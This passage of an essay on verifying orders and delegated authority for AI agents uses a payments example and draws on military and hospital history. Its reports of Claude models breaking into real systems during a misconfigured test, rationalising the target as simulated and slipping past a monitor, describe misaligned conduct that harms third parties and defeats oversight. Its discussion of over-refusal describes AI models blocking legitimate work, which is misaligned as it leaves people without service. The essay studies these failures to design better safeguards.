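*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Yet 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer could mislead people too.

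*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models from competing companies err together because they learn from much of the same internet text, go through similar training on human feedback, and have similar designs. It didn't test these explanations.

#### Does a different developer help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

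P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If each checker accepts 10 percent of false claims, both would accept 1 percent if their errors are independent and 3.7 percent if the correlation is 0.3.

The researchers tested 15 open models, mainly by training simple classifiers to judge from each model's internal state whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. Having two vendors therefore guarantees little, and a company should test the particular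 pair it plans to use on false invoices like those it might receive.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that works when nobody knows the right answers. Both models judge a claim and then its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they have certainly made a mistake together. The test can't detect models that are consistently wrong, such as two that accept the false statement and reject the true one.

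#### Do more models help?

Adding models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The study estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

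When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If they had been independent, that would have been about 0.02 percent. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent as the nine.

Later work supports this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2 percent, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail only 2.3 percent. Testing models two at a time can therefore understate the chance that all of them fail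 together, though 17 problems is a small number.

#### A fresh look at the same work

Some evidence favors using a second model as a reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that one model had written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one of those reviews combined with one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer. Song also left out one set of reviews of uncertain origin and had no raw output for the other same-model reviews. The result is encouraging but needs to be replicated.

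Song distinguishes two kinds of independence. A reviewer can be a different model, or the same model in a new session that doesn't include the conversation that produced the work. A company can get both by giving a different model only the finished work.

Neither kind is enough to verify the supplier's new account if both models rely on the same fraudulent email. Two models from one vendor are also exposed to the same faulty updates and outages. An administrator who can edit both models' instructions controls both approvals, like the technician with two fictitious users.

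### Choosing a second approver

The second approver can be a database lookup instead of another model. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models spot invented citations, found 30 that two models both missed. It suggests that catching these may require checking whether a database contains the cited work.

Fixed rules of this kind have served banks well. Because every credit needs a matching debit, a programmer who wants to add money to their own account has to take it from another one, where somebody may notice. The rules also apply no matter how persuasive an email is. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw, and a payment to a thief will pass if the thief's account is in the register.

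A person can notice that a payment makes no sense, or call someone who knows. But people get tired of approving things, and they can miss the same things a model misses. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers caught only six of the 116 that the automatic reviewer missed. If their misses had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16.

| Second approver | What it does best | How it usually fails | What it needs to receive directly |
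|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Checks exact facts, such as the account and the amount | It approves a bad payment that nobody foresaw, or relies on a false record | The pending payment and the supplier register |
| Person | Judges whether the payment makes sense, and can ask other people | They approve out of habit or assume that someone else has checked | The pending payment, on a device the agent can't control, and the record of the call to the supplier |
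| Second model | Reads every document and notices unusual details | It repeats the first model's mistake or believes a false document | The invoice, the order and the delivery record, without the first agent's conclusions |

For the $48,000 payment, the company should start with the rule, because it is inexpensive to run and applies the same checks however many payments it handles. The harness would check the account against the register, and the invoice against the order and delivery record, and refuse the payment if anything didn't match. A second model could then read the documents and put a suspicious payment on hold. It shouldn't be able to release a payment that the rule has refused, so fooling it would only remove one extra check. The drawback is that some honest payments will wait for a person to review them.

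The people involved should have different jobs. An accounts employee calls the supplier and enters the new account, but can't approve payments. The director approves payments but can't edit the register. A director who wanted to pay a relative's firm would then need an accounts employee to add the firm, and purchasing staff to record an order and a delivery, though the payment would still go through if they all conspired.

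One person can also end up with both roles without any conspiracy. If the director goes on vacation and names as deputy the employee who entered the supplier's new account, that employee can approve a payment to it. *Nuclear Command and Control* warns of the same problem in armed forces, where a commander's death shouldn't leave a deputy holding both halves of a code. The harness should therefore identify the person acting in each role, and refuse the payment if the same person entered the account and approved it.

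## Orders passed on by someone else, and delegated authority

On July 25, 1945, Thomas Handy, deputy to US Army chief of staff George Marshall, sent General Carl Spaatz the order to drop atomic bombs on Japan. According to Knight-Boyle, Marshall had asked Handy for a draft, General Leslie Groves wrote it, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, approved it without changes. Handy issued the order "by direction and with the approval of" Stimson and Marshall, a statement that did not mention President Truman. Truman later wrote that the final decision had been his, but Knight-Boyle concludes from declassified documents that Truman had no part in issuing the order.

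Spaatz therefore had Handy's word that two more senior men had approved. The order also gave him some authority of his own by letting him choose among four cities according to the weather. It covered further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the second one needed no new order.

Most orders reach the person who carries them out through somebody else, who may be acting in one of three roles:

- A courier carries an order unchanged. The receiver checks the original sender's signature or code, and the courier's honesty matters only if the order gets lost or delayed.
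- A reporter states that somebody else gave an order. The receiver has only the reporter's word for it.
- A delegate gives an order under authority that somebody else granted. The receiver checks who the delegate is and what the grant covers.

A message such as "The director wants this paid today" could come from someone in any of these roles, so the receiver has to find out which one the sender is in.

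Missile crews check the command center's codes and never the president's identity, so they take their orders from a delegate. This helps in war, because if an attack destroys the command center at the Pentagon, an airborne one can take over, and the crews can presumably check its orders the same way. But a false order from the command center would look valid to every crew, so requiring votes from two crews wouldn't stop it.

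A bank's list of signatories adds limits to this arrangement. A company's board tells the bank who may sign for payments and up to what amount, and the bank checks each payment against the list without going back to the board. Suppose the list lets the finance director sign for up to $50,000. If the director asks an assistant to sign instead, the bank should refuse, because the board authorized the director to make payments but not to add signatories.

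### Who speaks for whom

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, computer scientists at Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out exact rules for relayed requests in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). They wanted a server to be able to judge a request that had passed through a user's workstation, its operating system and an application.

Their theory deals in statements of the form "A says s," where A can be a person, a machine, a role or an encryption key. The central relation is "speaks for," written A ⇒ B. It means that whenever A says something, the receiver can proceed as if B had said it. A key speaks for its owner in this sense, and whoever holds a post speaks for the post. Two rules do most of the work:

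- If A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.
- If A ⇒ B and A says that C ⇒ B, then C ⇒ B. This is called handoff, because A hands its right to speak for B to C.

Let D be the finance director, K the director's signing key, and R the company's staff registry, which keeps track of whose key is whose. The harness of the payments agent receives an order signed with K and reasons like this:

1. R ⇒ D, from the company's own settings.
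2. R says that K ⇒ D, from a certificate that the registry signed.
3. Therefore K ⇒ D, by handoff.
4. K says "pay $48,000 to account 5520 7731," because the signature is valid.
5. Therefore D says "pay $48,000 to account 5520 7731."

The purchasing agent may have delivered both the certificate and the order, but it is not part of this proof. Lampson and colleagues point out that someone who receives a forwarded message of this kind can be as sure of its source as the person who forwarded it was.

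Now suppose the purchasing agent, P, merely writes that the director has approved. The harness then has

P says (D says "pay $48,000 to account 5520 7731").

Lampson and colleagues write the source of such a statement as P|D, or "P quoting D," and warn that P could be mistaken or lying. To conclude "D says," the harness also needs the premise P|D ⇒ D, which means the purchasing agent speaks for the director when quoting the director. Only the director, or someone who already speaks for the director, can supply that premise.

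The first line of the proof would let the registry order payments in the director's name, though its job is only to vouch for keys. A company would want to use the restricted version of the relation that Lampson and colleagues mention, in which A speaks for B only on certain subjects. They also concede that handoff is too permissive for groups. If every member of the finance department speaks for the department, any one of them could appoint an outsider to speak for it too.

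### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A delegate can stay within its authority and still do harm by using that authority for the wrong person. The term for this, "confused deputy," comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it replace the billing records with the debugging notes.

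The operating system had correctly identified the compiler and looked up its permissions. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and couldn't indicate which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more.

Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer who wants debugging notes would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer who has no capability for the billing file can't give one to the compiler.

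The payments agent could be confused in the same way. The purchasing agent can't send money, but it can ask the payments agent to. Under Hardy's approach, the company would give the payments agent no general permission to spend, so there would be none for somebody else to misuse. Each request would have to include an approval for that payment, and the harness would run the payment tool only for what the approval allows.

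### Why authority should only shrink

People who pass on authority can't pass on more than they have. If Aᵢ is the set of actions that link i of a chain permits, the last agent may do only what is in

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ,

which is the set of actions that every link permits. A new link can remove actions from this set but can't add any.

Suppose the board lets the director approve payments of up to $50,000. The director lets the clerk make payments of up to $10,000, and the clerk lets the payments agent pay only approved suppliers.

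| Payment | Board: up to $50,000 | Director: up to $10,000 | Clerk: approved suppliers only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 to an approved supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| $8,000 to an unknown firm | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| $48,000 to an approved supplier | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| $60,000 to an approved supplier | No | No | Yes | Refused |

An agent given only the clerk's instruction would have made the last two payments, so the harness needs either the whole chain or a single limit that someone has correctly worked out from it.

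The company can still pay the $48,000 if the director approves it directly. The board's grant covers that amount, and the clerk's $10,000 limit then doesn't apply. For $60,000, the director would have to ask the board.

Cryptography can enforce the shrinking. A type of token called a macaroon, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, lets each holder add a limit but not remove one. It uses a keyed function like the one that ties a bank customer's approval to a payment. In simplified form, the payment service has a secret key k, and the tokens are

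- T₁ = MAC(k; "up to $50,000"), which the service gives to the director;
- T₂ = MAC(T₁; "up to $10,000"), which the director gives to the clerk;
- T₃ = MAC(T₂; "approved suppliers only"), which the clerk gives to the agent.

The agent presents T₃ and the three limits, and the service repeats the calculation from k. To leave out the last limit, the agent would need T₂, which it can't work out from T₃.

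In Lampson and colleagues' system, a conclusion also expires as soon as any premise behind it does. If the registry's certificate is good for a year and the director's order until 5 p.m., the harness can rely on the result only until 5 p.m. Delegations lasted about 30 minutes, after which the program had to ask for a renewal. That suited people at workstations but not jobs that ran after the user had logged out. Lampson and colleagues proposed a separate service to renew authority for such jobs, but hadn't worked out the details. Companies that leave AI agents running overnight have to solve the same problem.

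The intersection of a delegator's authority and an agent's grant limits each payment but not the total. If a director may spend $50,000 a month and grants ten agents $10,000 a month each, each grant is within the director's limit, but together the agents could spend $100,000 a month. Somebody has to keep a running total for all of them.

Programs can also have authority of their own. Lampson and colleagues give the example of a file that a certain user may read only through an accounting program on a trusted machine. This is consistent with the rule, because the user passes on only the authority they have and the program contributes the rest. Combining them is safe if the program keeps track of which authority is which, which Tymshare's compiler couldn't do. In Lampson and colleagues' system, a program has to state that it is acting for a user, so it can't use the user's authority by accident.

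### What agents carry today

Many AI agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. Its main method of authorizing them is OAuth, according to Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OAuth is much older than AI agents. A typical use is to let an online calendar read a traveler's flight bookings:

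1. The traveler logs in to the airline's site and agrees that the calendar may read the bookings.
2. The airline gives the calendar an access token, which covers reading the bookings and usually expires after a set time.
3. The calendar presents the token whenever it needs the bookings, even if the traveler is offline.

The calendar never receives the traveler's password, and it can't cancel a flight. But the token proves only that the traveler agreed to this kind of access, not that they want any particular use of it. This hardly matters for a calendar that does the same thing every day, but much more for an agent that decides what to do after reading its email. The Frontier Model Forum observes that OAuth and similar systems assume predictable software and a single authenticated principal.

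A thief can often use a stolen token as easily as its owner can. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidance on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that it covers how to issue, verify and revoke them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting an agent each permission only for the task that needs it and revoking it right afterward, though this is awkward for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every morning.

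#### Delegation tokens

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose an extension of OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in. An agent would present three tokens:

- The user's ID token, which a login provider such as Google issues, shows who the user is. Websites already use these.
- The agent's ID token shows which agent is calling, and can list what it is able to do.
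- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

A service that checks all three tokens can confirm that a particular person authorized a particular agent to act within set limits. As with a signed order, the tokens remain valid even if a fraudulent email has fooled the agent.

The limits also have to be precise enough for software to enforce. South and colleagues suggest that users write them in ordinary language, for example that the agent may use one project's folders but not the financial ones. A model would turn this into exact rules, which the user would review before they took effect. The researchers acknowledge that users may miss mistakes in the translation.

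In one proposal, an agent that passes work to another also passes on its limits. For example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with its understanding of the limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or the first agent approves it. Letting the first agent approve seems risky, since anyone who had fooled that agent could get it to approve too much. It would be safer for ordinary software to compare the reply with the limits the user signed.

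#### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organizations, applies a similar idea to purchases, using signed records called mandates. A user who is present signs a mandate for a specific purchase that lists the items and the price. A user who will be away signs one in advance that describes what the agent may buy and within what limits. Another mandate goes to the payment network to show that an agent was involved.

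A mandate for a particular purchase is close to the finance director's signed approval of the $48,000 invoice. An advance mandate proves less, because the agent still has to choose what to buy, and a misleading web page could steer it to a bad purchase within the mandate's limits.

#### Standards for agent identity

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a white paper on agents in October 2025. The paper found existing standards adequate for simple cases inside one organization, but left open how authority should pass through chains of agents that belong to several organizations.

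NIST is also at an early stage. Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents, and asked the public how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" somebody. They left outside agents from untrusted sources for later, although these are the ones a company knows least about. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes the project as still planned. In October 2026, Booth followed with design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

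PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its AI agents. Companies are selling their own systems. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes one that controls what agents may do while they run, with optional hardware monitoring.

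| Credential | What it proves if valid | What it doesn't prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth access token | An account holder or administrator allowed this kind of access | That anyone wants this particular action | In wide use |
| Agent ID | Which agent is calling | That anybody authorized the request | Some products, no common standard |
| Delegation token | This user let this agent act within these limits | That the agent is doing what the user wants | Proposed in 2025 |
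| Mandate for one purchase | The user signed for these items at this price | That the user read it carefully | Open specification, released in 2025 |
| Advance mandate | The user signed these limits | That the user would have chosen this purchase | Open specification, released in 2025 |

### From a report to an approval

The purchasing agent's message that the director has approved the $48,000 payment is only a report. The purchasing agent's signature wouldn't show that the director approved the payment, and the message gains no authority by arriving as a tool result.

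The company could get from this report to an approval in several ways:

- The purchasing agent attaches an approval that the director signed for this payment. The harness checks that approval and ignores what the agent wrote around it.
- The harness asks the director, on the director's own phone. The report is still useful here as a reason to ask.
- The director has already signed a grant that lets the purchasing agent approve payments on the director's behalf, within limits. The agent's message then counts as an order from a delegate, if it is within those limits.

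A grant like that would be unwise for large payments or new accounts, because anyone who fooled the purchasing agent would in effect have the director's approval. It might be reasonable for renewing a $200 software subscription. But the director might not have the authority to make such a grant. The developer's rule requires the finance director's approval above $10,000, and whoever made that rule should decide whether an agent can give that approval in the director's place.

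The harness should check this invoice with the director. Once the director approves, the payment is within the board's $50,000 limit, and the payments agent has authority to make that one payment. The log should name the director as the approver and the purchasing agent only as the source of the report.

A report of approval can have more force outside the company. South and colleagues explain the legal doctrine of apparent authority, under which a company can be responsible for what its agent does if a reasonable outsider would think the agent was authorized. This means outsiders don't have to investigate every agent they deal with. So if the purchasing agent wrote to a supplier that the director had approved an order, the company might have to honor it even if the director had never heard of it.

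Courts have yet to settle how this applies to AI agents. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told a customer, but it lost because the chatbot was part of its website. A company should therefore control what its agents can tell outsiders about approvals, as well as what they can pay.

### Is checking every link too slow?

The payments example has two agents and a few people. A large team might have hundreds of agents passing work to each other, and a check at every step could take up much of the time the agents were meant to save. The Frontier Model Forum notes that agents working in parallel already make it impractical for people to review each output. South and colleagues add that an agent might have to sign in separately to every service it uses, much as people do when they set up a new email program. The agent could skip this by presenting its delegation token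 directly, but the service would then have less assurance that the token was still current.

People can't review every link, but software can check a signature in well under a millisecond, so checking five would add very little to the seconds a model often takes to write a reply. Even the computers of the early 1990s could do this kind of checking. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, by Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, describes a system that checked credentials by the rules of a formal logic and was fast enough for "a substantial user community."

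Much of the delay comes from finding the certificates, which may be on distant servers. The agent making a request can collect them beforehand, so the harness only has to check that they fit together. The harness can also keep a record of links it has already checked. If an agent sends 1,000 requests an hour and the harness looks up the agent's authority every 30 minutes, the harness makes 2 lookups an hour instead of 1,000. Canceled authority could then keep working for up to 30 minutes, so the harness should look it up again before a $48,000 payment.

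Most messages between agents don't need a full check. An agent that asks another to summarize a contract isn't spending money or changing a record, although the harness should keep track of where the summary came from. The company can reserve the full check for the few tools that pay, delete, publish or change permissions.

Cancellation is harder to make fast, because the harness has to reach a service that records cancellations. Lampson and colleagues found it very hard to make such a service both highly secure and always available, so they suggested using two. A well-protected service, which can be offline most of the time, issues authority for a long period, and a second service that is always online confirms it for short periods. The harness accepts the authority only if the first service issued it and the second currently confirms it. An attacker who took over the online service could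 keep canceled authority in effect for longer, but couldn't create new authority.

A company can also shorten the chain. If the director's phone sends the signed approval straight to the harness, the harness doesn't have to check any agents in between.

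## Genuine orders that should be questioned, and the cost of refusing

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War, was training to become a missile launch officer. His instructors described the checks that stop a launch crew from acting alone, and Hering thought they were thorough. But they didn't mention any check on the president. After class he asked an instructor about it, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

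In the resulting letter, which he reads from in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), Hering wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience," because he would be relying on blind faith in one man's judgment. The Air Force took him off the course about six days before graduation. He told a board of inquiry that his oath as an officer required him to carry out only lawful orders. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force held that he had no "need to know" how to tell whether a launch order was lawful. He had to leave the service and became a long-haul trucker.

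Checking the codes in the launch procedure wouldn't answer his question. The codes can show that an order came through the proper channels, but they would be just as valid if the president had decided to start a war on a whim.

### Who can judge whether an order is lawful

US military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. According to Knight-Boyle, the maximum penalty for disobeying a lawful order is five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. Obeying an unlawful order can also be a crime. According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*, obedience is usually a defense at a court-martial, but not if the service member knew the order was unlawful or if any person of ordinary sense would have known.

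Someone who receives a doubtful order could therefore face punishment either way. The military's court-martial manual makes the choice easier by letting service members infer that an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal." An army could hardly function if every soldier asked for a legal opinion before obeying. Soldiers are still responsible for refusing orders that are obviously illegal given what they can see, such as an order to shoot prisoners.

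A launch order's lawfulness is rarely obvious to the crew. A nuclear strike, like any other attack, has to serve a military purpose, distinguish military targets from civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its objective. Greg Weaver, who has experience with US nuclear planning, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if planners could demonstrate to a lawyer that it would save 170 million Americans. A launch crew receives only a short coded message, without the president's reasons for the strike or any indication of whether anyone has attacked the United States, and the strike's lawfulness can depend on both.

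Knight-Boyle concludes that only the senior officers at the command center, and probably the head of US Strategic Command, would have enough information to refuse, because they can see the early-warning data and speak to the president. The answer to Hering is that a launch officer can't know whether the order is lawful and, like everyone else below those senior officers, has to trust that they checked.

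### Asking before refusing

General Robert Kehler, who ran Strategic Command until 2013, described that check to a Senate committee in 2017. He said he would have refused an illegal order from the president. A senator then asked about an order that had skipped the usual consultation. Kehler said he would have had to find out whether such an order was legal. He would have told the president, "I have a question about this," and said he wasn't ready to proceed. When the senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said, "I do not know exactly."

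Kehler later told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own operations center why the president was calling about nuclear weapons at all. He would then have considered whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If he saw no clear reason for the order, he would have asked the president for more information before considering a refusal.

Questioning an order has a practical advantage over refusing it, because the officer doesn't need to be certain that the order is unlawful. A president with a good reason can give it, and the delay may be enough to bring in other advisers. But if missiles were already on their way, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide, which leaves little time for questions. Kehler told the senators that commanders would then turn to a "playbook" of options that lawyers had reviewed in advance. Lawyers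 can settle beforehand whether a target is lawful, but not whether the missiles on the radar are real.

One objection is that all of this depends on a few people asking their commander in chief hard questions. Senior officials have sometimes doubted that the normal procedure was enough. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about President Nixon's behavior that he told officers to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, gave a similar instruction near the end of President Trump's first term. Neither man had the authority to impose such a check, and Knight-Boyle points out that officers had no duty to follow either instruction.

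Weaver thinks a president who orders a strike out of the blue is unlikely to get one. He worries more about an erratic president during a war, when the president has wide authority and it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified alongside Kehler, defended the reliance on people. He said engineers could have built a system without them decades ago, but every generation of leaders has considered that foolhardy. Feaver is right that people can prevent some disasters, because a machine that only checked codes would obey every authentic order. Still, nobody knows how reliable the human check is, because no president has tested it.

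### The doctor on the telephone

A hospital study published by Charles Hofling and colleagues in 1966 offers some evidence on how often people question an order that looks wrong. A man calling himself Dr. Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of the drug Astroten, and said he was in a hurry and would sign the form in about ten minutes. The label on the box gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The hospital also didn't allow nurses to give medicine on a telephoned order, and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list.

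According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before the patient got one. About half of the 21 hadn't noticed the dose was too high, and the others assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse.

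Rank and Jacobson tried something similar in 1977 and got nearly the opposite result.

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never heard of | Someone using the name of a doctor they knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar | Valium, which they knew well |
| Help | Asking someone meant delaying an urgent request | Nurses could consult colleagues freely |
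| Nurses who set out to give an overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

The researchers changed three things at once, so nobody knows for certain which mattered. A familiar name should, if anything, have made the order more convincing. The nurses' knowledge of the drug and the chance to ask colleagues therefore probably explain most of the difference.

But neither of these guarantees that someone will object. In a 2020 study that Simply Psychology also describes, 48 teams practiced resuscitating a child, and half of them followed an incorrect drug order from an actor playing a senior doctor.

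A locked cabinet that couldn't release more than the maximum dose would have stopped every nurse in Hofling's study, including those who never read the label. Where no fixed rule applies, the payments agent needs enough knowledge to be suspicious and somebody to ask other than the person who gave the order, as Rank and Jacobson's nurses had. It can get that knowledge from the purchase records.

### Real orders based on a mistake

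On January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. A preliminary federal investigation found that a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill two minutes earlier, according to WABE's *Worker Who Sent Hawaii False Alert Thought Missile Attack Was Imminent*. The drill message mistakenly included the words "This is not a drill," and an officer on the next shift believed it and sent the public alert. Early reports, which Knight-Boyle repeats, had instead blamed an employee who pushed the wrong button.

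Maui Now reports that the officer heard those words but not the word "exercise," which the message repeated three times. Investigators knew this only from a written statement, because they hadn't been able to interview the officer.

The drill message came from a supervisor at the agency, so it was authentic, and checking who sent it would have reinforced the officer's mistake. The officer needed independent evidence about the missile, which the military could have provided because its sensors had detected nothing.

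In 2026 several AI models made the reverse mistake and treated the real world as an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. The models broke into real organizations' systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January.

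The instructions were genuine, and attacking the fictional company was permissible. But the permission depended on the target being fictional. Three of the models reacted quite differently to signs that it wasn't:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company, which had the same name as the fictional one. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped.
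- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself into believing that everything was simulated, and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behavior matches what their developers intend. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. A closer look showed that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

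The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents with altered information. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when it had clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model carried on in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

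These results make the false premise a weaker excuse for the models, which worked for 10 to 34 hours, than for the officer in Hawaii, who had minutes to react. But none of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack, and Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual steps without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. This supports keeping an agent's explanations from its reviewer, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which did read the model's reasoning, accepted the premise that the environment was simulated and missed the incident.

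In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models stated before every harmful action, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

Clearer instructions about what is real wouldn't solve the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access.

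A company that tests its payments agent should therefore make sure test payments can't reach the bank, whether or not the agent treats them as real. Outside a test, an email with the line "This is only an exercise, no money will move" should have no effect on what the harness allows.

### When checks block a real order

These cases all favor more questions and stricter checks, but a check can also stop a genuine order that somebody urgently needs. Feaver, testifying alongside Kehler, called the nuclear version of this problem the "always/never" dilemma. The United States wants its weapons always to work when the president gives a valid order, and never to work otherwise. Measures that help one aim can harm the other. If commanders far from Washington are allowed to launch on their own authority, an enemy can't disarm the country by killing the president, but a confused commander could start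 a war.

Britain leans toward "always" on its missile submarines. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each submarine, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The crew can reportedly fire without a code from London, since there might be nobody left to send one. A captain would first have to conclude that the government was gone, and one reported test is whether BBC radio is still broadcasting.

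The British prime minister's letter to a submarine captain is an authentic order from someone with the authority to give it, but it may be years old, and the prime minister can't know the circumstances in which the captain will read it. Nobody could ask the prime minister about it then. Britain accepts these weaknesses because without the letter, the submarine couldn't respond at all.

Hospitals have a gentler solution for patient records, often called "breaking the glass" after the cover on a fire alarm. Doctors can normally open only their own patients' records. If an unconscious stranger arrives in the emergency room, the doctor can override this limit, often by giving a reason, and see the record at once. The system logs the override, and someone reviews it later.

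The override replaces a check before the action with one afterward. This makes sense when delay could kill the patient and misuse would do less harm, although a breach of privacy can't be undone. It also requires that the hospital can identify the doctor, that the doctor has something to lose, and that someone reads the log. If staff override the limit every day, reviewers will have too many cases to examine and the limit will restrict very little.

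This approach is unsuitable where misuse would be disastrous and irreversible. An audit after an unauthorized missile launch would come too late to prevent the harm. Payments fall in between. The company could let a deputy release up to $5,000 to a long-standing supplier when the finance director is unreachable, with a review the next morning, but it shouldn't allow an emergency payment to a new account. The agent shouldn't be able to invoke the override itself, because the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it and a fraudster can easily claim there is an emergency.

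AI models can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2, a leading open model at the time, refused 38 percent of them outright. Newer models do much better, but the problem can return, as it did when Guo and colleagues trained a model without the harmless requests that look forbidden.

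A refusal can do harm that is easy to miss because nothing visible happens. If the agent refuses every invoice that contains the word "urgent," honest suppliers don't get paid, and the staff will soon look for a way around the agent. The agent should hold only the doubtful payment, give the reason, and say who could resolve it. Kehler said he would do much the same.

### Should stopping need less proof than acting?

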